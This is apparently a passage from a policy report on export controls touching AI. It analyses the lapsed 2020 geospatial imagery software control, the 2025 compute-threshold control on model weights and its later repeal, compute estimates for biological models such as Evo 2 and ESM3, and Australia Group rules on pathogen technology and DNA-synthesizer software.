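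The society was concerned about networks with rotation built into their design, such as Harmonic Networks. When the input image rotates, these networks' internal results rotate with it, so they do not have to learn each orientation separately. Such a design might meet that condition if "rotational pattern" is read broadly. But these networks reduce the need to normalise samples, so software built around one could easily fail the normalisation condition.

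The risk to car companies was probably smaller than the broad reading of "geospatial" suggests. Other vehicles appear upright in images from a car's camera, so developers have little reason to normalise rotation. Laser scans were a more realistic concern because software often displays and analyses them from above, where vehicles point in all directions.

The Internet Association (2020), a trade group for internet companies, overstated the rule's reach when it objected that the rule covered "widely available machine learning applications and imagery with no nexus to national security". The entry does not control imagery, and software that anyone can download and pass on is not subject to the EAR. The objection is stronger for commercial products sold worldwide under ordinary licence terms, because a foreign competitor could supply the same customers without BIS's approval.

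BIS did not change the text in response to any of these comments. When it amended the entry in 2021 and 2022, it changed only the expiry date.

### Whether it was an emerging technology control

Law firms also disagreed about which legal power BIS had used. Burke, Jalinous and colleagues (2020), of White & Case, called the rule the first "emerging technology" control. Ropes & Gray's *Key Takeaways from the First Unilateral Controls Issued Pursuant to the Export* (2020) described it as the first step towards new controls under the Export Control Reform Act. Akin Gump instead considered it a control under the 2012 series and not under section 1758, the part of the Act on emerging technologies. Flicker and colleagues took the same position.

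The 2020 rule supports Akin Gump's view that the control was not issued under section 1758. It cites the Act as a whole for its authority, follows the procedures of the 0Y521 series and does not mention section 1758. The confusion is understandable, because section 1758 covers emerging technologies and the EAR describe items in the 0Y521 series as "typically emerging technologies". Akin Gump suspected that BIS chose the series for speed, since section 1758 would have required it to publish a proposal and take comments before the control took effect.

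BIS described the control differently in its *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). It called the software "an emerging technology" and its own actions "consistent with Section 1758", but did not say that it had used section 1758 in 2020. BIS most likely imposed the control under the older series and later counted it towards its duties under the Act.

The label made little practical difference. Both routes require the government to seek international agreement and allow about three years to get it. The extra scrutiny of foreign investors followed from the regional stability control, so it did not depend on section 1758. The distinction matters mainly for tracking the section 1758 process on AI, which had not yet produced a control by January 2020.

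### The Wassenaar proposal and the lapse

To keep the entry for more than a year, the United States had to propose the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which it did in 2020. The group did not meet that year because of the pandemic, and BIS's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) extended the entry to 6 January 2022. BIS then extended the entry to 6 January 2023, explaining that the group's limited work in 2021 had not left enough time to discuss the proposal.

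The pandemic is only a partial explanation, because the members agreed on other new controls in December 2021. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Updated to Reflect Multilateral Regime Changes* lists the ones BIS adopted the following August. They covered two semiconductor materials, design software for an advanced type of transistor, and a combustion technology for gas turbines. BIS said all four met the criteria of section 1758. The group was therefore able to approve a control on specialised software that year, but did not approve the one on software for analysing geospatial imagery.

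The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so any one of its 42 members could block the proposal. In *The multilateral export control regimes*, a survey for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Brockmann reports that Russia's invasion of Ukraine severely affected the group, to which both countries belong. The group still held its first regular plenary since 2019, in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December 2022.

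The Wassenaar Arrangement's 2022 plenary adopted new controls, but none on software for analysing imagery. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2022 Outcomes* (2022) mentions supersonic flight technology and a type of submarine motor, but only as examples, so it does not rule out other decisions. BIS's *Implementation of 2022 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions and Request for Comments* (2023) is better evidence because it lists the 14 entries that the agency revised to implement the plenary's decisions. None of them covers software for analysing imagery.

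The public documents do not explain why the proposal failed. Russia could have blocked it, but its membership did not prevent agreement on the other items. Another possible reason is foreign availability, since SPIE had argued that countries outside the group, which does not include China, might already have software beyond what the entry described. Wassenaar members do consider this. They removed a class of silicone fluids from their list because countries outside the group had learned to make them, according to BIS's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023). Members may also have found the text too vague or too easy to avoid.

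Even if the Wassenaar Arrangement's members had agreed to adopt the control, some software would have remained exempt. The Arrangement's list exempts software in the public domain, as well as most software that shops or websites sell to anyone without restriction, if customers can install it without much help from the supplier. A developer could have avoided the control by selling its suite that way.

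Without an international control, BIS could keep the entry past 6 January 2023 only if the Under Secretary made the required determination and BIS published it. The regulations contain no sign of this. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, which reproduces the table of 0Y521 items as it stood in June 2026, still gives 6 January 2023 as the date on which the software becomes EAR99, and the latest amendment it lists is the extension of January 2022. BIS's own *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* has the same date and amendment history.

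The control has therefore lapsed, and the complete suite has been EAR99 since that date. The entry is still in the table, but BIS seems to leave expired entries there. For example, the table still lists the epoxy, with an EAR99 date in November 2016. The table's heading allows for BIS to reissue an entry.

Exporters who read the description but miss the date could easily think they still need a licence. Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, still had its notice on the *Issuance of Export Control Regulations Related to a Type of Artificial Intelligence* on its website in July 2026. The notice says that the software needs a licence for every destination except Canada, and asks staff to report any such software they know of to the export compliance office.

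## The 2025 control on model weights above a compute threshold

The geospatial entry described step by step how a product had to work, but the control on model weights that BIS issued in January 2025 relied almost entirely on training compute. ECCN 4E091 covered the weights of closed-weight models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, whatever the models were for. BIS never enforced the entry and removed it from the Commerce Control List in November 2026. It is still the clearest example of an export control based on training compute.

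### What the entry covered

The entry depended on two defined terms. "Parameters" included biases, which are constants the network adds to its intermediate results, as well as weights. "Operations" meant the mathematical operations in pre-training, the long first phase of training, and in any later training, including fine-tuning. In fine-tuning, a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller and usually more specialised set of data. Collecting and preparing the data did not count, and the computing a model uses to answer queries did not count either.

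If the training run was large enough, the entry covered everything the model had learned. It did not use the terms "specially designed" or "required", so an exporter had no reason to search old marketing plans for evidence of intent or to work out which weights were responsible for a particular capability.

Exporters needed a licence for every destination, including Canada, which the geospatial control had exempted. BIS would presume approval for customers headquartered in the United States or 18 partner countries and territories, and presume denial for everyone else. BIS justified this strictness on the grounds that anyone can copy and send weights with ordinary computers, and that a terrorist group that obtained them once could permanently keep the model's full range of capabilities.

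### How to count the operations

The entry included a worked example of the count for a single-layer network in which each of *I* inputs connects to each of *O* outputs. The network has one weight per connection, so it has *N* = *I* × *O* weights.

To process one training example, the computer multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total. That makes two operations per weight, or 2*N*. The computer then works backwards through the network to calculate how each weight should change to reduce the error. This backward pass takes twice as many operations, or 4*N*, so each example costs 6*N* in total. For *D* training examples, the total is:

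operations = 6 × *N* × *D*

For a language model, *D* is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text it processes. In a DNA model, a token can be a single letter of the genetic code. The formula only approximates the count for larger networks, which also perform operations that do not grow in proportion to the number of weights. The legal test used the full count of operations, including steps such as convolutions, regardless of hardware.

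### Published models and the models behind them

BIS left published weights out of the entry partly for reasons specific to AI. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged that the best open-weight models were less powerful than the best closed ones. Small companies were using open weights to build specialised products, such as translation software, and independent researchers were using them to study safety and defences against cyberattacks. BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed the risks.

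A second exemption covered closed models that had fallen behind the open ones. An exporter first had to identify the most advanced published model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. The exporter then had to estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. Any closed model trained with fewer operations was exempt. The effective threshold was therefore 10²⁶ operations or this estimate, whichever was higher.

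If matching the best open model were estimated to take 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be exempt. The estimate was not supposed to fall when training methods improved, so those improvements would not cause an exempt model to need a licence later. Exporters could rely on guidance from BIS, or on technical opinions from the Department of Energy and the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tested advanced models. They could also ask BIS for a classification.

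BIS reasoned that nobody would divert a closed model when a more powerful one was free to download. This makes sense for general models but is less convincing for specialized models, because the exemption compared the number of training operations, not abilities in a particular field. In the example above, a closed protein model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have been exempt even if no published model came close to it at designing proteins. The comparison was imperfect even among general models, because a company with unusually efficient secret methods could have trained an exempt closed model that was better than any published one.

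A third provision covered weights that developers produced by training an open model further and then kept private. Because these weights were unpublished, they could otherwise have fallen under the entry. BIS exempted them unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of "the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever was higher. The preamble gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but exporters had to follow the figure in the entry.

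The reference to "Note 2" was also unclear, because the entry had two notes with that number. One defined operations, and the other exempted closed models that had fallen behind. BIS probably meant the second. On that reading, the 25 percent limit would matter only once matching the best open model took more than 10²⁶ operations, since 2.5 × 10²⁵ is a quarter of 10²⁶.

### Allied companies and foreign-made weights

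One licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization, was available for the weights. It covered companies located and headquartered in the United States or the 18 partners, which included Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Canada. These companies could also receive the weights at sites in most other countries if they stored them in a facility that met specified security guidelines. The exception did not cover sites in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China.

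An American laboratory could therefore have sent its weights without a licence to a Japanese company in Tokyo, or to that company's data centre in Brazil if the site was secure enough. Sending them to a Brazilian company in either place would have required a licence, and BIS would have presumed denial. The same was true of a Polish company, because the list included only 10 of the European Union's 27 members.

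BIS also extended the control to weights made abroad. A foreign direct product rule makes some foreign-made items subject to US law because they were made using American technology or equipment. The 2025 rule did this for weights that met the 4E091 test if the developer had trained them on advanced chips or servers that were subject to the EAR. A French laboratory that trained such a model in France could have needed a US licence to send the weights to Brazil, even if no American had worked on the model.

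BIS argued that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. Fine-tuning the weights on other chips did not exempt them from the rule. The rule did not cover a foreign detector or protein model trained on the same chips unless it met the 4E091 test.

### Why BIS used compute

Governments worry about what a model can do, and compute is an indirect measure of that, which BIS called "a reasonable proxy". BIS cited research showing that a model's performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the compute used. Researchers disagreed about whether a developer should spend a given amount of compute on more parameters or more data, but BIS found a general consensus that performance improves as compute increases, "given a fixed model architecture".

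That condition matters for narrow models because it limits compute comparisons to models of the same kind, such as a smaller and a larger chatbot built in the same way. A chatbot and a DNA model differ in design, training data and outputs, so using 50 times as much compute would not make the chatbot better than the DNA model at designing a virus.

BIS also had a practical reason for using a compute threshold. Developers of advanced models set a compute budget before training starts, so they know roughly how many operations they will use. A company could therefore work out whether it would need a licence before it had a model to test.

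BIS chose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations because weaker models were already stored around the world and available from foreign suppliers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models, at about that level, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. BIS acknowledged that better measures of capability might appear and promised to consider them.

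Controlling weights also helped protect developers' safeguards, which make a product refuse dangerous requests and are easier to remove for someone who has the weights. An adversary without the weights would have to train its own model, which BIS thought would take thousands of advanced chips and several months or more. BIS restricted large chip exports in the same rule, so the controls on chips and weights were meant to reinforce each other.

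### Biological models fell far below the line

BIS's first example of a dangerous model was one trained on data about "chemical compounds or biological sequences". BIS warned that such a model could help people without expertise make chemical or biological weapons. That description fits Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025 by the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, and its partners. It also fits ESM3, a protein model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024.

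Evo 2 has about 40 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on about 9.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives:

6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about 1/45 of the threshold. Evo 2 relies partly on convolutions, so the formula is less exact than for a standard language model, but no plausible correction would raise the estimate to the threshold.

The way a developer counts tokens can more than double its compute estimate, as it does for ESM3. The largest version of the model has 98 billion parameters, and EvolutionaryScale reported 771 billion unique tokens. Those figures give about 4.5 × 10²³ operations, but the company reported 1.07 × 10²⁴ because the model processed much of its data more than once. Each repeat takes as much computing as the first pass, so *D* has to include it. The company's total corresponds to about 1.8 trillion tokens.

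The formula gives much too low a figure for an image detector, because a convolutional network reuses the same filter weights thousands of times on each image. A better method is to multiply the operations needed to process one image by three, to include the backward pass, and then by the number of images processed in training. If a satellite detector needs 250 billion operations per image and its developer trains it on 120,000 images 500 times over, the total is 3 × (250 × 10⁹) × (60 × 10⁶), or 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations.

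| Model | Parameters | Training examples, including repeats | Operations | How far below 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 40 billion | 9.3 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 45 times |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | About 1.8 trillion tokens | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | About 90 times |
| Hypothetical DNA model ten times the size of Evo 2 | 400 billion | 9.3 trillion tokens | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 4.5 times |
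| Hypothetical satellite detector | 70 million | 60 million images | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ | About 2 million times |

None of these models would have needed a licence under 4E091. Evo 2 would have reached the threshold if it had been about seven times larger and trained on about seven times as many tokens. It would have been exempt at any size, though, because its developers published the weights. EvolutionaryScale kept the largest version of ESM3 private at launch, so whether that model would have needed a licence depended on the compute threshold.

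The allowance for further training of open models was also large by the standards of biology. It was 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, about 11 times the compute used to train Evo 2. A company could have taken a published general model, trained it on far more biological data than was used for Evo 2, and exported the resulting unpublished weights without a licence under this entry.

BIS may have been thinking of a very large general model with a lot of chemistry and biology in its training data, rather than a model like Evo 2. The threshold might well have caught such a general model. BIS described the danger as a model that gives non-experts "protocols and troubleshooting information". A general chatbot can do that, whereas a DNA model produces sequences that only someone with laboratory skills could use. But BIS did not draw this distinction, and anyone who read only the preamble could easily have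 concluded that the rule controlled specialised biological models.

### Specialists built from larger models

A narrow model could still exceed the threshold if its developer built it from a large closed model. Suppose a company has a general model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and qualifies for no exemption. The company fine-tunes a copy on private records of protein experiments, using another 10²¹ operations. The entry counted pre-training and fine-tuning together, so the fine-tuned model's total is 3.00001 × 10²⁶. Its weights would have needed a licence even if fine-tuning had left it useful only for proteins.

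If the company had fine-tuned an open model of the same size, the result would have been exempt, because 10²¹ operations is far below the allowance for further training. The entry treated the two fine-tuned models differently because of the models they came from, even though they might design proteins equally well. This makes some sense if the worry is that a buyer could recover the closed model's general abilities from the fine-tuned version, but little sense as a test of how dangerous that version is in biology.

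Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small additional set of weights, called an adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. An adapter does nothing without the original model. The entry probably still covered adapters, because it applied to "any value learned during training" and an adapter's values are part of the combined model. A company that sent only the adapter to a customer who already had the original model could have argued that the adapter was not covered, and the entry did not address that case.

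The entry also had a rule on training data generated by other models. If more than ten percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If that other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the operations used to train it as well. The likely purpose was to discourage distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs to give it some of the same abilities.

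This rule could have covered very small specialized models. For example, a 100-million-parameter model that predicts whether a protein is toxic might need 10 billion tokens of training data, and its own training would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. But if the closed model from the earlier example had generated a fifth of the data, and the data was unpublished, the count would rise to more than 3 × 10²⁶.

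The developer could have avoided this by publishing the generated data. Using an open model to generate it would have helped almost as much, because only the operations for generating the data would then have counted. Splitting the work among several closed models would not have helped, because if together they supplied the data for more than ten percent of the training, the developer had to add the training operations of the largest model.

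It is less clear how the rule applied to a satellite detector whose developer had used a large closed model to label real photographs, because the entry did not specify whether labels alone counted as generated data.

### Few firms, but few specialists

The main argument for the threshold is that it burdened very few companies, because only a developer with thousands of advanced chips could train a model that large. BIS said it wanted to address "only the starkest risks" at the frontier and leave the vast majority of AI technology alone. It estimated that the whole rule, including the much broader controls on chips, would add about 800 submissions. A university group with a protein model could have determined in a few minutes that the entry did not apply.

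The threshold was also easier to apply than the geospatial control, which used the unclear term "rotational pattern". Engineers can calculate the number of operations from the model's design and the length of the training run. A test based on capabilities would have required someone to build the model and then find out whether it could help make a weapon, which is difficult and possibly dangerous.

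This advantage was smaller for companies that built on other developers' models. A company that fine-tuned a closed model, or trained on its outputs, would have needed to know how much compute the original developer had used, which leading laboratories often keep secret.

The main objection is that the threshold misses specialised models, which can become highly capable in their field with a small fraction of the compute used to train a chatbot. All of Evo 2's training compute went into DNA, while a chatbot's training also has to cover law, cookery and many other subjects. The threshold could also have covered harmless models. A weather model trained with 10²⁶ operations would have needed a licence unless an exemption applied.

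Lowering the threshold would not have solved the problem. A general threshold of 2 × 10²⁴ would have covered Evo 2, had its weights been private, but also many general models that BIS considered too widespread to control. A threshold low enough to cover the satellite detector would have covered a large share of commercial AI. A single threshold for every kind of model cannot separate a dangerous specialized model from an ordinary chatbot, which is why an earlier US reporting requirement had a lower threshold for biological models.

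BIS argued against controlling smaller models on the grounds that foreign competition made controls on "general purpose models behind the frontier" ineffective. This argument does not fully apply to specialist models. It may hold for many of them, but BIS did not examine whether foreign developers had equivalents of the leading biological models.

The rule's chip controls also would have done little to stop a foreign developer from training its own specialist model. A BIS exception let a single customer in most countries receive chips with a combined "total processing performance" of up to 26.9 million each year without a licence. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. For the 16-bit numbers common in training, the allowance comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations per second.

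Chips rarely run at full speed in training. If they averaged 40 percent of full speed, one year's allowance of chips could have trained a model of Evo 2's size in about 38 days, while a model at the 10²⁶ threshold would have taken almost five years. The allowance was therefore suited to keeping frontier models out of reach, but it would not have prevented someone from training a biological model of Evo 2's size.

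### From non-enforcement to removal

BIS published the rule in the last days of the Biden administration and gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. The department called the policy behind the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive". BIS therefore never enforced the licence requirement for model weights.

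The announcement did not repeal the rule, although its title referred to a "rescission". According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision that Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested, the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026. Commerce told GAO that it had only begun to rescind the rule, which would remain in the Code of Federal Regulations until the rescission was complete.

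GAO also concluded that the decision not to enforce was a rule, because it set aside licence requirements for everyone they covered. Commerce should therefore have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. The department argued that it had only told the public how it would use its discretion, but GAO noted that Commerce expected a "significant positive impact on the marketplace". GAO's decision did not order BIS to start enforcing the rule, but it meant that a company exporting covered weights without a licence was relying on Commerce's promise not to enforce, since the law had not changed.

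BIS tried to complete the repeal earlier in 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it in March. According to the government's published agenda, the plan was to rescind parts of the 2025 framework and replace them with something simpler.

BIS formally repealed the framework in an interim final rule published on 19 November 2026 and effective the same day. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule removed most of the 2025 framework, including several licence exceptions and ECCN 4E091. The rule's Federal Register citation is 91 FR 74970 (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026).

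4E091 is therefore no longer on the Commerce Control List, whereas the geospatial entry has expired but is still in the regulations. An exporter could easily miss the removal of 4E091, because copies of the regulations from August 2026 still refer to it. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the new rule as a measure on remote access to chips and does not mention model weights.

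Without entry 4E091, the weights of even the largest closed models are EAR99 unless some other entry describes them. The rule on foreign-made weights also no longer serves a purpose, because it applied only to weights that met the 4E091 test. BIS can still restrict particular exports without a list entry, as the Commerce Department did in its June 2026 letter to Anthropic.

The November rule still uses a compute threshold, but it applies to the capacity of a data centre rather than the compute used to train a model. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, counted across linked data centres. BIS is accepting comments until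 19 January 2027.

This threshold is also high compared with what a biological model needs. A data centre could stay just below it and still provide a Chinese company with about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, assuming 16-bit operations at 40 percent of full speed. That would be enough to train a model of Evo 2's size in about 12 weeks.

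## What the Australia Group controls on technology and software cover

Evo 2 and ESM3 fell far below the compute threshold of the 2025 control, and the 2020 control applied only to imagery software. The control lists that deal directly with biology come from the Australia Group. They cover dangerous organisms and toxins, the equipment for making them, and the know-how related to both.

### How the Group works

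Fifteen countries founded the Australia Group in 1985, after a UN investigation into the Iran–Iraq war found that precursor chemicals and equipment for chemical weapons had come from several Western countries. According to Brockmann's *The Australia Group at 40* (2025), the Group began covering biological weapons in 1991 and now consists of 42 countries and the European Union. Australia chairs it permanently and runs its small secretariat.

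The Australia Group makes all decisions by consensus, so one member can block a proposal. The Wassenaar Arrangement works the same way, but Russia belongs to it and not to the Australia Group. A meeting of licensing and policy officials makes most changes to the Group's control lists, usually without needing approval from the annual plenary. The Group can also use a silence procedure, in which a provisionally accepted proposal passes unless a member objects by a set date. Brockmann finds that the Group has been the most consistent of the four main international export control groups at agreeing on changes to its lists.

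The lists bind exporters only through national or EU law, which can lag behind the Group's decisions. For example, BIS's *Implementation of Australia Group Decisions From 2021 and 2022 Virtual Meetings* (2023) carried out a decision on biological safety cabinets 14 months after the Group made it.

Kazakhstan, Albania and Montenegro have declared that they follow the Australia Group's lists without being members, and many other non-members use the lists in their own laws.

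### What the lists contain

The Australia Group has five control lists. One covers chemical weapons precursors, another covers chemical manufacturing equipment, and a third covers plant pathogens. The other two matter most for biological models.

The Australia Group's *List of Human and Animal Pathogens and Toxins for Export Control* (2026), dated 27 March, has 57 entries for viruses, 22 for bacteria, 22 for toxins and two for fungi. They include the Ebola viruses, the anthrax bacterium and ricin. The virus entries are numbered to 58 because the Group removed number 27 in March. The United States Government's *Australia Group Common Control List Handbook* (2024) identifies number 27 as lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus, which mice carry.

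These entries cover physical material, namely live cultures, isolated toxins and anything deliberately contaminated with a listed agent. A virus counts whether it is natural or built from scratch in a laboratory. Vaccines are exempt if a regulator has licensed them or approved them for clinical trials.

The list also covers genetically modified organisms and "genetic elements", such as genomes and plasmids, which are small rings of DNA that can carry genes into a cell. The test depends on the source of the gene:

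- For a listed virus, it is enough that a gene, or the product a cell makes from it, is specific to that virus.
- For a listed bacterium or fungus, the gene must be specific to the organism and must also pose a significant health hazard or be able to "endow or enhance pathogenicity".
- For a listed toxin, the genetic element must code for the toxin or one of its subunits.

A harmless gene is therefore on the list if it is specific to a listed virus, but not if it comes from the plague bacterium. The Group interprets enhanced pathogenicity broadly, to include changes such as easier transmission, a wider host range, resistance to medical treatment and the ability to escape detection.

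The Group's examples of genetic elements, which include chemically synthesized ones, are most naturally read as physical things. A text file containing a virus's genome is probably not a genetic element, because it cannot infect anything until a laboratory turns it into DNA or RNA. The lists could cover such a file only as technology.

The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2025), dated 1 October, covers 11 types of equipment, often only if they meet a minimum size or performance level. Fermenters, for example, are on the list if they hold 20 litres or more. The document also contains the Group's clauses on biological technology and software.

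### The technology clause

The clause covers technology "directly associated with" listed pathogens and toxins or listed biological equipment. It applies only "to the extent permitted by national legislation", so members may control less. The clause also covers "licenses", which presumably means permission to use someone's patented or secret methods.

The clause does not mention genetic elements separately, although they are in the same list as the pathogens. The United States still controls technology for developing and producing them under entry 1E001, and BIS (2023) counts everything in 1E001 as controlled by the Group.

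The Group defines technology as "specific information necessary for" the development, production or use of a product. Its definitions of those three terms fit machines better than they fit microorganisms.

| Stage | The Group's definition | Example for a listed fermenter | Example for a listed virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | All stages before production, such as design, design research and prototypes | Engineering drawings | Plans for a modified strain |
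| Production | All production phases, such as manufacture, assembly and testing | Assembly instructions | A protocol for growing the virus |
| Use | Operation, installation, maintenance, checking, repair, overhaul or refurbishing | An operating manual | No obvious example |

Technology can take the form of technical data or technical assistance. Technical data means recorded information, such as blueprints, formulae, tables, manuals and, as in the US definition, "models". Technical assistance includes training, consulting and working knowledge, and can be purely oral. A virologist who explains an unpublished growing protocol to a foreign laboratory by telephone has transferred technology.

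The Group does not define "directly associated with". The phrase might cover only information about the listed item itself, or it might also cover a general cell culture method that the recipient plans to use on a listed virus. The narrower reading seems better because technology has to be "specific" information, and a general method is not specific to any one virus.

The clause exempts information in the public domain, basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The Group's test for the public domain is close to the US test for published material, and copyright does not count as a restriction.

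The research exemption differs more from its US counterpart. The Group exempts work that mainly seeks new knowledge of fundamental principles and is "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". A vaccine project has a practical aim, so it probably does not qualify even if the scientists intend to publish everything. The US exclusion for fundamental research depends largely on whether the scientists intend to publish, so it could cover the same project. Both sets of rules exempt published results, but the difference could matter to a team that shares unfinished work across borders.

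Under the Group's controls, a member's approval to export a listed machine also covers the minimum technology that the same customer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair it, so the exporter does not need a second approval for that technology.

### The software entry agreed in 2021

The Australia Group controls cover any technology that has the necessary link to a listed item, but they cover software only where a list specifically includes it. The biological equipment list includes software just once, in an entry attached to machines that make DNA and RNA. A program that runs a fermenter is not on the list, even though the fermenter may be.

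A nucleic acid synthesizer makes strands of DNA or RNA with a sequence the user supplies, and an assembler joins shorter strands into longer ones. BIS added certain synthesizers and assemblers to ECCN 2B352 after the Group agreed in 2017 to control them.

These machines weaken controls on physical samples, because a buyer who cannot get a licence for a virus might try to build it from its published sequence. In its proposed rule *Commerce Control List* (2020), BIS found that software could operate the machines to make pathogens and toxins "without the need to acquire controlled genetic elements and organisms". It concluded that someone could exploit the lack of a control for biological weapons purposes.

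BIS proposed the control in November 2020 under section 1758, the US process for emerging technologies. The Group provisionally accepted the same control at a virtual meeting in May 2021 and then adopted it through the silence procedure. BIS's final rule, published in the Federal Register (2021), took effect on 5 October 2021 and created ECCN 2D352. By contrast, BIS had imposed the geospatial control first and then failed to get the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt it.

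The entry covers software that is "designed for" the assemblers and synthesizers on the list and is capable of "designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". Software cannot physically build DNA, so "building" presumably means directing a machine to do it.

A program sold with a listed synthesizer meets both conditions if it takes the sequence of a gene, works out which pieces the machine should make, and directs the machine to make and join them. A program that only runs the machine's pumps from a finished set of instructions meets only the first condition, because it designs nothing. A general sequence editor may help with design, but it fails the first condition because it was not designed for these machines.

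The second condition applies to any functional genetic element, dangerous or not. Software that can design and build the gene for human insulin is "capable of" making one, so the entry covers that software if it is also designed for a listed machine. One commenter on BIS's proposal objected that the "capable of" test gives too little weight to purpose, and that an exporter might not know everything its product could do. BIS replied that a control limited to software designed for making pathogens and toxins would have been "far too narrow".

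The first condition is also looser than BIS's description of its proposal, which referred to software "for the operation of" the machines. The final entry covers software "designed for" them, which could include a design program that prepares files for a listed machine without operating it. The entry also does not use the term "specially designed", so a developer cannot rely on the exemptions in the US definition of that term, such as the one for general-purpose development.

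The software entry covers programs designed for listed machines, so its scope changes whenever the machine entry does. The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-use Biological Equipment and Related Technology and Software* (2022) covered machines designed to make DNA strands longer than 1,500 bases with error rates below 5 percent in a single run. The 2025 list lowered the threshold to 500 bases and removed the error-rate condition. Three bases code for one amino acid, so the threshold now corresponds to a protein of about 167 amino acids instead of 500. A machine designed to make strands of up to 1,000 bases was not on the 2022 list but is on the current one, and the software entry now applies to programs designed for it, although the entry's wording has not changed.

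The 2025 wording may also no longer cover machines that only join strands made elsewhere, because it refers to "synthesizers or synthesizers and assemblers".

Like the Wassenaar list, the Group's list exempts software in the public domain and software on general sale that customers can install themselves. This means a developer could probably avoid the control by publishing its program.

BIS expected the control to produce only about 15 licence applications a year. Thompson Hine warned in *BIS Issues Final Rule Expanding Controls on Export of Biotechnology Software* (2021) that the control could be significant for US life sciences companies, partly because it applied to many countries. Both can be true, because a company has to classify its software even if it never needs a licence. BIS also noted that many US university and military laboratories used such software, and it expected some applications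 to concern foreign students and staff.

Another commenter supported the control for a different reason. Some laboratory synthesizers could have built-in software that checks orders for dangerous sequences, and the commenter worried that people who easily obtained that software could learn to disable the checks.

One commenter argued that section 1758 authorises controls only on "technology" as the regulations define it, and not on software. BIS replied that "technologies" in the statute also includes goods and software. On that view, BIS could use section 1758 to control a trained model whether its weights count as software or technology.

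### How US, EU and UK law carry the clauses over

The US list divides the Group's technology clause among several entries. Entry 1E001 covers technology for developing or producing listed pathogens and genetic elements, and 2E001 covers technology for developing listed equipment. These entries cover only "required" technology, the part peculiarly responsible for a controlled characteristic, rather than everything "directly associated with" a listed item. A protocol that works equally well for a listed virus and its harmless relatives could be "directly associated with" the listed virus without being "required" for it.

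US controls go further than the Group's text in other respects. 2E001 covers technology for developing the synthesizer software, while the Group's clause mentions only pathogens, toxins and equipment. BIS acknowledged in its 2020 proposal that this control would be unilateral. Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Expands Export Controls Related to Certain Life Sciences Software* suggests that the technology could include "proprietary algorithms", which are closer to a trained model than blueprints are. The Group also defines an export as a shipment or transmission "out of the country", so the US deemed export rule has no basis in that definition.

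The US wording on genetic elements has also differed from the Group's. UCCS's *Genetic Elements & Genetically-modified Organisms* (2023), a copy of the US entry as of 11 January, covers genes specific to a listed virus but does not mention the products cells make from them. The Group's current list includes both. The difference could matter for a protein design model, whose outputs describe proteins rather than genes. But BIS clarified the US entry later in January 2023.

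The EU puts the Group's lists into Annex I of its dual-use regulation. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items (Annex 1)* (2025) gives compliance with the Group's commitments as one reason for updating the list regularly. Annex I limits its technology controls to what is "required" for listed goods, so a European developer faces much the same test as an American one.

The two systems differ more on destinations. According to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade software company AEB, exporting an Annex I item from the EU always requires a licence. BIS generally does not require one for sending the synthesizer software to other Group members. A company in Paris would therefore need an authorisation, possibly a standing one, to send the software to Boston, but a company in Boston generally would not need one to send it to Paris.

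The EU can also add items to its control list without the Group's agreement. According to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*, the 2025 update mainly reflected decisions the international groups made in 2024, but it also added items on which those groups could not agree unanimously. The EU could list a type of biological model in the same way. The Commission adopted the 2025 update on 8 September 2025, before the Group's October list appeared. The EU published its next update on 19 November 2026.

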